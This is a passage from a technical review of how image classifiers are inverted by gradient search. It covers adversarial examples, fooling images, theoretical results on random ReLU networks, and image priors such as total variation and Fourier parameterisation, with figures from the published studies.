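The sum includes the loss at every step of the search, so the best θ is one that makes the loss low within a few steps. Training alternates between two stages. With θ fixed, the method runs a batch of searches and stores every intermediate z. It then draws stored values at random and adjusts θ to reduce the loss at each one. After many rounds, values of z from early in a typical search map to inputs already close to a solution.

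Their main test was to invert StyleGAN, a generator of realistic images. Two steps with the trained mapping gave reconstructions at least as good as those from 20 ordinary steps. After 2,000 steps, the mapping still had an advantage of 15% on faces and 10% on cats, although it was trained only on faces. This suggests that ordinary search had settled on worse solutions or was still improving very slowly.

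Part of the benefit came from the change of coordinates itself. After 200 steps on cats, the loss was 4.62 for ordinary search, 3.82 with an untrained, random mapping and 3.50 with the trained one. Liu and colleagues write that a random mapping consistently beats ordinary search, but after 200 steps on faces, the loss was higher with the random mapping (2.72) than with ordinary search (2.57).

None of their tests inverted class scores. One reconstructed human poses, and another defended classifiers against adversarial examples. The defence changed an image by gradient search, but its loss measured whether the network's features for related images agreed, not how close a class score was to a target. With class scores, the mapping would affect both which of the many solutions the search finds and how quickly it finds one.

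Random restarts are a simpler aid. *Defense-GAN* (2018) removes adversarial changes from an image by finding the closest image a generator can produce, and it reports that the number of restarts has a very large effect on classification accuracy.

The search can also be done one layer at a time. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) first searches for an input to the last layer that gives the desired output. That input becomes the target for the layer below, and so on down the network. A penalty keeps the mean and spread of each layer's input close to those of real data. Each search uses gradient steps instead of the pseudo-inverse in the backward methods of Rossen and of Pattichis and colleagues, so the method also works for layers with no simple algebraic inverse. Small errors build up on the way down,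 and a final search through the whole network corrects them.

Tong and colleagues plotted the loss around a solution for CLIP's image network and found that the surfaces for single layers were much simpler and flatter than the surface for the full network. The plots don't show the loss far from a solution. On CLIP, 200 layer-by-layer steps followed by 600 full steps took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 23.2 seconds for 3,400 full steps from a random start. The shorter search also reached a much lower final loss than one from a random start. But in these experiments the target was a feature vector instead of a class score, and the search ended at the output of the first layer instead of at the pixels.

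### Step sizes, plateaus and local minima

Better coordinates and better starting points can help with slow progress, plateaus and local minima, so their success doesn't show which of these was the cause. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues came closer to separating the causes in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They searched for adversarial examples near 1,000 MNIST digits, first with common settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with 10,000 random starts as well. The table gives the share of digits for which the search found no misclassified image.

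| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The step sizes are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing add a penalty on the class scores during training, and adversarial training uses adversarial examples as training data.

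Even the weakest search never failed on the ordinary network. With logit squeezing, the weakest search failed on 70.6% of the digits and the strongest on 5.0%. Better step settings accounted for 31.6 points of that 65.6-percentage-point difference, and restarts for the other 34.0. With clean logit pairing, step settings accounted for 33.3 points and restarts for 25.0. The 88.0% figure for adversarial training does not necessarily mean that the searches failed, because many of those digits may have no adversarial example within the permitted range.

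The split between steps and restarts is only approximate. Each pixel could change by at most 76.5 in either direction, so a step of 50 covers about a third of the range and can jump over a small bump or a flat area. Restarts help with both local maxima and plateaus. Mosbach and colleagues saw many local maxima for the penalised networks in two-dimensional slices through input space, but at a peak in a slice, the function may still rise along one of the other 782 dimensions.

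Running the search for more steps is sometimes enough. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that a related training method made the surface bumpier, but the search still succeeded when it ran longer. In other cases, more steps hardly help. For a CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

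Rounding causes some plateaus. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 classifier for which almost every entry of the input gradient was zero, because its scores were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient and made the same search far more effective, without changing any prediction. The problem affects searches that move away from a class whose probability rounds to 1, but not searches that minimise cross-entropy towards a different class.

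Croce and Hein also compared the effects of step size and loss on 43 classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. A standard search left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss based on score differences, where a lower figure means a more successful search. They then adjusted the step size automatically, halving it when progress slowed and returning to the best image so far. This lowered the two figures to 54.00% and 49.46%. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by at least 4.4 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by less than one. The standard search already used the best of three step sizes, so the improvement over a badly chosen one could be far larger.

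For an ordinary classifier and a single target class, a search that stops short is more likely to have an unsuitable loss, a poor step size or too few steps than to be in a true local minimum. In networks whose training has distorted the loss surface, the starting point becomes a major cause of failure, but the evidence can't show how much of this is due to local minima and how much to plateaus. None of these classifier experiments set a target for every class probability at once. A search that does may fail much more often, because changing the image to correct one output can make another worse.

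## Why a successful search returns an adversarial-looking image

When a search reaches its target, the loss is close to zero whatever the image looks like, because the loss depends only on the classifier's output and the target. If a photograph of a cat and a square of static both score 10 for "cat", they have the same loss, and nothing in the search favours the photograph. In a typical example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a search for "bell pepper" on a version of the ImageNet classifier AlexNet started from random pixels and returned fine-grained noise, which the network classified as a bell pepper.

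Photographs also make up very little of the preimage. For a 224 × 224 image, the preimage of a single score normally has 150,527 dimensions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways, partly because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The small part of input space they occupy is called the data manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, estimated its size for two standard datasets by finding the directions in which the images vary most. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions hold 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 do. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so those 216 directions hold only about 7% of its variance.

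However, the search follows the input gradient rather than picking a point from the preimage at random. The gradient points in the direction where the score rises fastest for a given step length, whether or not natural images lie that way. If faint static raises the cat score faster than the outline of an ear does, the search adds static. This doesn't explain why faint static has such a large effect on the score.

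### Tiny changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered how small an effective change can be. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it. Their search minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with every pixel between 0 and 1, where |r| is the size of the change and c sets how heavily size counts. They varied c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label, and used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. They named the resulting images adversarial examples.

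"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes altering randomly chosen photographs of various objects so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich", although a person could see no difference. Over 64 examples, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

A comparison on MNIST showed that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

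Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in input space. They suggested that these pockets might lie close to every ordinary image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number, yet be so improbable that a test set would almost never contain one. They presented this as a possible explanation and said they did not understand how often such images occur.

### How small changes add up

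A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which works even for a linear classifier. If its weights for one class are w, adding a change η to the image x gives the score

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

plus the bias. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The score then rises most if η adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel value contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the total increase is εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values. Enlarging the image makes n larger but leaves each individual change just as faint.

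A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per value, which is one brightness step, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a two-class classifier, that is enough to raise a probability from 0.05 to 0.95. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of n. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, it is

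√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change has 388 times the effect, although both changes are equally faint. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a network with an invisible change, while heavy random noise often failed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, because units such as ReLUs, which are linear in pieces, make networks easier to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step from the original image:

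η = ε sign(∇L),

where L is the loss for the correct class. If the network were strongly curved, one step based on the gradient at the starting image should often fail. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the changed digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

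They also tried a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored patterns and is therefore far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the changed digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. The linear explanation predicts this difference in confidence, but one small network of an unusual type is limited evidence.

The same work gives reasons to doubt that adversarial images lie in scattered pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for one digit, the scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong predictions stayed the same over a wide range. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an adversarial example for one network often fools another. When they enlarged the changes made for one MNIST network to a distortion of 0.1, a second network trained on the same images misclassified 98% of the digits, and a third trained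 on entirely different images misclassified 43%. Random noise of that size caused an error rate below 3%. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to have the same tiny, isolated pockets, but if they learn similar weights, the same directions change their scores.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation by testing a strict version of it. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within one linear region, so the paper checked whether real images and their fast-gradient-sign versions lie in the same region, and found that they don't. The network was also less linear toward the adversarial example than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. The result does rule out a shared region, but for small changes to add up, the gradient only has to stay roughly the same between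 the two images. It can do so across many region boundaries if each one switches a single unit among thousands.

### Searches that start from noise

The linear argument also applies when the search starts from random noise instead of a photograph. Suppose a linear classifier with 1,000 classes gives them all the same score for a noise image, and the target is a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If the other scores stay the same, the cat score must rise by about 9.1 to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.9. With the weights used above, an aligned change of 1.5 brightness steps per pixel value is enough. If all brightness values are equally likely, the noise has a standard deviation of about 74 steps, so a search that stops when it reaches the target returns almost exactly the noise it started with.

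*Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs* (Weber, 2021) describes the same thing in deep networks. A search that starts from a purely random image often ends at a nearby image that looks almost the same but gives almost exactly the target output. In such cases, the noise in the result is left over from the starting image, because the search could reach the target without removing it, so it doesn't show what the classifier has learned about cats.

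Goodfellow and colleagues also found that random noise can produce a confident prediction without any search. They gave 10,000 random images to a maxout network trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 59.8%, and a radial basis function network made no errors.

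These rates probably exaggerate the problem for valid images. The pixel values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of them fell outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a nearly linear network's scores become more extreme as its inputs get larger.

Obtaining a particular class is harder. The maxout network classified none of the random images that fooled it as an 8, and 45.3% of them as a 5. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single gradient step from random noise towards a chosen class. The step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They could draw new noise and try again whenever it failed.

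Slightly changing a photograph and searching from noise use the same gradient but reveal different faults. The changed photograph still shows the original object, so the new label is wrong. Noise has no correct label, so the fault is the classifier's high confidence. Even without a "none of these" option, the classifier could give every class about the same probability. Fixing a network's errors on random noise may not protect it against a search that starts from noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on random noise, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

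### Unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence

If the search starts from a blank image or an average of photographs, the result has no noise left over from the starting image. Any pattern that appears comes from the search, and the result can still be unrecognisable. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) examined this with AlexNet and with LeNet, a digit classifier trained on MNIST.

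The search methods were gradient ascent and two versions of an evolutionary search. Both versions kept the best image found so far for each class, altered a randomly chosen one, and replaced the current best for any class on which the altered image scored higher. One version started from random noise and changed pixel values separately. The other evolved small networks that calculate a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular shapes, symmetry and repetition.

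| Search | Classifier | Confidence in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| separate pixels | LeNet | median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| regular patterns | LeNet | median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| separate pixels | AlexNet | median 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| regular patterns | AlexNet | median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| gradient ascent | AlexNet | 99.99% for the images shown |

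The gradient search began at the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and raised the probability of the target class until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Evolving individual pixels worked much less well on AlexNet, but it still produced images for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence.

The regular patterns contained features of the predicted class. An image classified as a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and one classified as a baseball had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search has to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything that makes up a typical member. Many images also contained many copies of one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly. More buttons could therefore raise an image's score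 as a remote control, even though a real remote has a limited number.

They then tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. This did not help LeNet, for which evolution still found unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For AlexNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of pattern generator into the extra class. It had therefore partly learned to detect the generator's style, which wouldn't necessarily protect it against a different search.

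Nguyen and colleagues mainly attribute this to classifiers learning only how to divide input space between classes. In a high-dimensional space, the region assigned to a class can be much larger than the part its training images occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "lion" region, far from every boundary, yet also far from any photograph of a lion. They suggested that a model which also learned how probable each image is might be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such generative model on MNIST, and it misclassified 97.5% of digits after a fast-gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25. Learning to model images is therefore not enough, though that test used altered digits rather than images generated from scratch.

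### Directions that training leaves alone

A classifier may respond to patterns that never appear in photographs because training left its response to them unchanged. In the earlier worked example, the score was 2x₁ − x₂, and the search from (0, 0) ended at (0.879, −0.439). If the second pixel was black, with a value of 0, in every training image, then the derivative of the training loss with respect to the second weight was always zero, because it contains the pixel value as a factor. The weight therefore kept its random initial value of −1. It has no effect on the scores of the training images, but it does affect the search. The image (1.10, 0) also reaches the target and has a black second pixel, like all the training images. Gradient descent doesn't find it because the second weight is part of the gradient and moves the second pixel away from 0.

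Melamed and colleagues proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that all the training images lie in a linear subspace of the d-dimensional input space, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. At each training step, the change in a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training images, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

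Let x₀ be any image in the subspace, m the number of hidden units and k the number that are active at x₀. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the perpendicular part of the input gradient at x₀ has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

For MNIST-sized images, d is 784. If the training images varied only along their 153 main directions, ℓ would be 631. With half the hidden units active, the bound is 0.45, so the score initially changes by at least 0.45 per unit moved in the steepest perpendicular direction. This bound holds for any number of training images. For comparison, an image whose pixel values have a typical size of 1 has a length of 28.

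The theorem assumes that the network uses ReLUs and has no biases, that training changes only the first layer, and that the initial weights are normally distributed with variance 1/d. A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small change will alter the prediction, because the gradient may change along the way. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small change is enough, and that a single perpendicular direction works for every image in the subspace. But that proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 784 pixels and the natural logarithm, this allows at most three hidden units. With 150,528 pixel values, a network of 100 hidden units would need about 67,000 perpendicular directions, which is more plausible for photographs.

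Their experiments support the explanation outside these limits. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, some with smaller initial first-layer weights. The smaller the initial weights, the larger the perpendicular change needed to alter a prediction. The change needed within the subspace stayed nearly the same, as one would expect if the perpendicular sensitivity comes from the initial weights.

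Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, should remove this leftover sensitivity, but Szegedy and colleagues still found adversarial examples in MNIST networks trained with it. Weight decay multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, so with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, only 0.7% of their initial size remains after 100,000 steps. For linear classifiers, raising the strength of the penalty from 0.0001 to 1 only increased the average distortion required from 0.062 to 0.14, while the error on unaltered test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%.

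Leftover initial weights are therefore at most part of the cause. Real images don't lie exactly in a linear subspace, and they vary slightly in the directions outside it. Training can give those directions large weights, perhaps because the slight variation helps to separate the classes. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens when the data manifold is curved, as it almost certainly is for photographs.

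### Networks with random weights

Even an untrained network can be sensitive to small changes in its input. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights and a single output whose sign determines the class. They proved that, for any given input x and most such networks, following the gradient changes the sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 150,528 values, that distance is about 1/388 of ‖x‖.

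The proof in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) makes the reason clear. For an input of length √d, whose values have a typical size of 1, the output is usually no larger than a constant, because the positive and negative contributions of the hidden units largely cancel. The length of the input gradient is also roughly constant, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear there. A single step of constant length is therefore enough to push the output past zero. For an image with 150,528 values, a step of length 3 would be less than 1% of the image's length.

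This also answers part of the objection about linear regions. A random ReLU network has boundaries between linear regions at very short distances, and its gradient jumps slightly at each one. Bubeck and colleagues had to treat this scale separately in their proof, but the jumps are too small to disrupt the overall linearity.

Later papers extended the result to more kinds of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a broader range of two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers deeper networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers convolutional ones. The table gives the main assumptions of four of the theorems. All four assume random weights, which are normally distributed except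 that Bubeck and colleagues give the output weights equal sizes and random signs.

| Theorem | Type of network | Assumptions about size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth; each layer far narrower than the one before | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many | one gradient step |
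| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth; no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | one gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation | fixed depth; number of channels does not grow too much between layers | one gradient step |

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Bubeck and colleagues also proved their result for smooth activation functions, without requiring the number of hidden units to grow with the number of inputs. The restriction on depth is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost the same for every input, so no small change to the input would reverse the output's sign.

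These theorems concern the sign of one output, which is a far easier target than a probability of about 0.999 for one class among 1,000. So they don't conflict with Vrabel and colleagues' failure to reach that probability on an untrained GoogLeNet.

The theorems also don't show that trained networks behave the same way. Melamed and colleagues make this objection, and Bartlett and colleagues list it as an open question. In one small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after rescaling every digit to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away. This happened even though every hidden layer had 100 neurons, while the theorem requires the layers to shrink.

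The theorems establish that a small effective change need not reflect anything the network has learned, since high-dimensional inputs and a nearly linear response are enough to produce one.

### Why the patterns are so fine

The search often produces fine-grained patterns, which the points above don't explain. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that searches without constraints fill the image with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Carefully adjusting the step size doesn't remove them. A long search may also produce some of what the unit really detects, but the fine patterns dominate the image.

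Part of the reason lies in how convolutional networks reduce the size of an image. Many use strided convolutions, in which the filter moves several pixels at a time. Consider a one-dimensional example in which a filter three values wide moves two positions at a time. Let all its weights be 1, and let the score have a derivative of 1 with respect to each output of the layer. Every second input value falls under two positions of the filter, and the values in between fall under only one. The backward pass adds up the contributions, so the input gradient is

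2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …

In two dimensions, the same layer gives a grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. The derivatives entering the layer from above were all equal, but the gradient leaving it varies from pixel to pixel in a regular pattern. A filter four values wide would remove the pattern here by covering every input twice along each dimension. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time, so some columns of pixels fall under three filter positions and others under two. With trained weights, the pattern also depends on the weights at each position within the filter.

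Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only one position in each patch receives a derivative. The gradient below the layer therefore consists of isolated nonzero values.

The search adds these gradients to the image at every step. A strided convolution favours the same positions each time, so its pattern builds up until it is visible. Photographs rarely contain such patterns, so training has seldom corrected the network's response to them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation, but say that researchers don't fully understand why the patterns form.

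### Newer classifiers

More accurate classifiers still have this problem. In 2026, Pattichis and colleagues obtained random-looking images from DINOv3-Base, but some or all of that randomness may be noise left over from the starting images.

The experiments that Gupta, Adami and Dolson published in 2025 are more informative because they started from a black image. The search made 50,000 attempts, each changing at most one colour value, so at least two-thirds of the values must have stayed at zero. The resulting images were black with scattered coloured dots, yet ViT-B/16 assigned them a median probability of 99.6%.

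The same method reached a median confidence of 96.9% on AlexNet, compared with the 21.59% that Nguyen and colleagues obtained in 2014 by changing individual pixels. The two studies measured confidence somewhat differently, but the gap suggests that the low 2014 figure was due more to a weak search than to any resistance in the network.

The result for ViT-B/16 also shows that two of the possible causes are not necessary. The search started without noise, so no starting noise could remain in the images. It also used no gradient, so grid patterns from strides and pooling could not have shaped them. Accepting any random improvement was enough to find images that resemble no photograph but receive high probabilities from the classifier.

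## Choosing one image with penalties and image priors

The black images with coloured dots that ViT-B/16 classified so confidently are correct answers to the inverse problem. To get a more natural answer, a search needs some reason to prefer one correct image to another. Researchers usually supply it by adding a penalty R(x) that is large for images they don't want. The search then minimises

L(x) + λR(x),

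where L is the loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty that favours images resembling natural ones is one kind of image prior. A fixed limit on the pixels, or a generator that can only draw certain images, can do the same job.

### The most probable image

The word "prior" comes from probability theory. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the classifier's output, an image x has a probability density proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Suppose also that the target t is a noisy reading of the output, and that image x gives this reading with a density proportional to exp(−L(x)). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the density of x once t is known is proportional to

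exp(−L(x) − λR(x)).

The image that minimises the penalised objective is therefore the most probable image, given the target.

The most probable image need not be a typical one. With R(x) = ½‖x‖² and λ = 1, the prior treats every pixel value as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical draw is static, with a length of about √150,528 ≈ 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, but the most probable image, before the target is taken into account, is zero everywhere. The prior ranks images only by length, with shorter ones more probable, so it doesn't capture what photographs look like.

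In the worked example, that is enough to pick out one answer. The images with σ(2x₁ − x₂) = 0.9 form a line, and each of them can be written as

(0.879, −0.439) + a(1, 2)

for some number a. The two parts are at right angles, so the squared norm is 0.966 + 5a², which is smallest when a = 0. The smallest solution is (0.879, −0.439). Plain gradient descent found the same point earlier, but only because it started from (0, 0). With the penalty, the starting point no longer matters.

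This guarantee depends on the solutions forming a straight line or a flat surface. The solutions for the score |2x₁ − x₂| form two parallel lines, and the smallest solution on one line is as close to zero as the smallest on the other. If the score instead equals u when u = 2x₁ − x₂ is positive and −u/2 when u is negative, the smallest solution is unique again, but a search from (0, 1) with a weak penalty ends close to (−1.76, 0.88), twice as far from zero as the smallest solution. Each side of u = 0 has its own minimum, and the penalty is too weak to move the search from one to the other. A deep network has curved preimages and perhaps separate branches, so a penalised search can return any of several local minima.

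### Why a penalty misses the target

Linden and Kindermann had used a penalty of this kind to find an input close to a chosen reference input. Lu and colleagues objected that such a search cannot match the target exactly unless the reference input already produces it. Calculus bears them out. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖x − r‖², where r is the reference, then at a minimum

∇L(x) = −λ(x − r).

An exact match would make the left side zero, and then x would have to equal r.

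The table shows how far the score is from its target in the worked example, with r = (0, 0) and a loss of half the squared error on the score.

| λ | Image | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (0.879, −0.439) | 2.197 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | (0.862, −0.431) | 2.154 | 0.896 |
| 1 | (0.732, −0.366) | 1.831 | 0.862 |
| 5 | (0.439, −0.220) | 1.099 | 0.750 |

Lu and colleagues supported the objection with a counterexample, a trained network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output. The target output was 0.5, and the reference input did not produce it. They ran gradient descent with momentum for 10,000 iterations at several penalty strengths, and the search failed to converge even when the penalty was small. They concluded that the penalised formulation is "unreasonable or incorrect".

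That verdict is too harsh for most purposes. The gap between the output and its target shrinks as λ does, and a probability of 0.896 instead of 0.9 rarely matters to someone who wants to see what a classifier responds to. The gap does matter if the aim is to find the nearest input that produces an exact output. Lu and colleagues concede that a small penalty can give inputs nearer the reference than an unpenalised search does, but point out that these are usually not the nearest ones.

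Their alternative is to make the match a condition instead of a term in the loss:

minimise ½‖x − r‖² subject to f(x) = t, with every input within its permitted range.

Any solution now has the right output by definition, and the user can replace the distance with another quantity, such as the value of a single input. But a non-linear condition makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum much worse than the best one. Lu and colleagues also say that their method needs more time and memory than plain gradient search. To speed it up, they replaced each sigmoid with straight segments between 14 points, which introduced a new error. For a small network with a target of 0.9, one resulting input had an output of 0.909.

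An input that reproduces the output exactly can still be unrealistic. Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. For each of the network's outputs for 30 setosa flowers, they searched for inputs that gave the same output while making each measurement as small or as large as possible. Because the search selected for extreme values, all 240 results had at least one measurement near zero, which no real flower has, yet the network classified every one as setosa.

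### What each hand-made prior removes

Penalizing the squared norm keeps the search from raising a score without limit by enlarging the pixel values. It also removes any part of the image that has no effect on the output. It can't remove noise that does affect the output, because the norm ignores where the pixels are, so a photograph has the same norm as the static produced by shuffling its pixels.

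In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square with a sixth power, summing |xᵢ|⁶ over the pixel values. A pixel at half the typical brightness adds 1/64 as much to the penalty as a typical pixel, and one at twice the typical brightness adds 64 times as much. The penalty therefore barely affects ordinary pixels and acts almost like a limit on the range of pixel values. In their 2016 paper, they also added a hard limit, but kept the penalty because pixels otherwise tended to saturate.

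Both penalties treat all the pixels alike, which can be a mistake. In an earlier version of the worked example, the second pixel was black in every training image, so (1.10, 0) would have been a more natural answer than (0.879, −0.439). The penalty x₁² + 100x₂² accounts for this by weighting the square of the second pixel 100 times as heavily as that of the first. Among the images that reach the target, this penalty is smallest at (1.096, −0.005).

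For real images, the most useful fact to build in is that neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Total variation penalises the differences between them:

R(x) = Σ [(difference to the right)² + (difference below)²]^(β/2),

where the sum runs over all the pixels. A checkerboard has a large difference at every pixel, so it is very expensive, while a smooth sky costs almost nothing. The exponent β determines how the penalty treats edges. Along a row, a rise from 0 to 1 costs 1 when β = 1, whether it happens in one jump or in four equal steps. When β = 2, the jump still costs 1 but the four steps cost only 0.25, so the search prefers a blurred edge.

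Setting β = 1 allows sharp edges, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it left isolated spikes in the image. The network samples some positions more heavily than others, so changing the image only around those positions matches the target output with the smallest penalty. They chose β = 2, which removed the spikes but also blurred the edges.

Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. One such blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It erases a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, halves one that repeats every four pixels, and keeps 99% of one that repeats every 31. If each gradient step adds the same amount of all three patterns, the finest never appears, the middle one never exceeds the amount added in one step, and the coarsest can grow to about 99 times that amount. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert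 point out that blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty on each wave pattern in the image, with a weight that depends on its frequency. Like total variation, blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels of similar brightness, preserves edges somewhat better.

Random shifts remove patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grid. Before each step, the search moves the image a few pixels in a random direction, so it minimises the average loss over many positions. The strided convolution described earlier gave the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1. When the image moves by one position, the gradient for the same pixels becomes 1, 2, 1, 2. The average over the two positions is 1.5 everywhere, which removes the grid pattern. Random shifts don't remove a texture that raises the score wherever it appears.

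Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also rotated the image by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5% at each step. These changes can make an exact target harder to match, since an image that matches on average over many positions may not match when it isn't moved. For this reason, Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 method runs 300 steps with shifts and then, when reconstructing an image, another 50 without them, which slightly reduces the error.

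The last of these methods changes the variables being searched instead of adding a penalty. Suppose the search in the worked example adjusts x₁ and a new variable u, with x₂ = 0.1u. The derivative for u is a tenth of the derivative for x₂, and a change in u moves x₂ by a tenth as much, so x₂ moves 100 times more slowly than before. Starting from zero, the search ends at (1.096, −0.005). This is the same image that the weighted penalty selected, and its prediction matches the target exactly because the loss contains no penalty. However, the result again depends on the starting point.

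Fourier parameterisation, the search over wave patterns described earlier, applies this idea to whole images. It rescales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. The search then changes coarse waves, which dominate photographs, quickly and fine waves slowly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a similar adjustment for colours, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Even with every other prior switched off, the method reduced the fine patterns. But the searches were still improving when they ended, so the fine patterns might have grown in a longer run.

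These hand-made priors are still used. *SALVE* (2025), a method for finding and editing the features inside an image classifier, visualises each feature with a squared norm, total variation and random transformations.

### Inverting a network layer by layer

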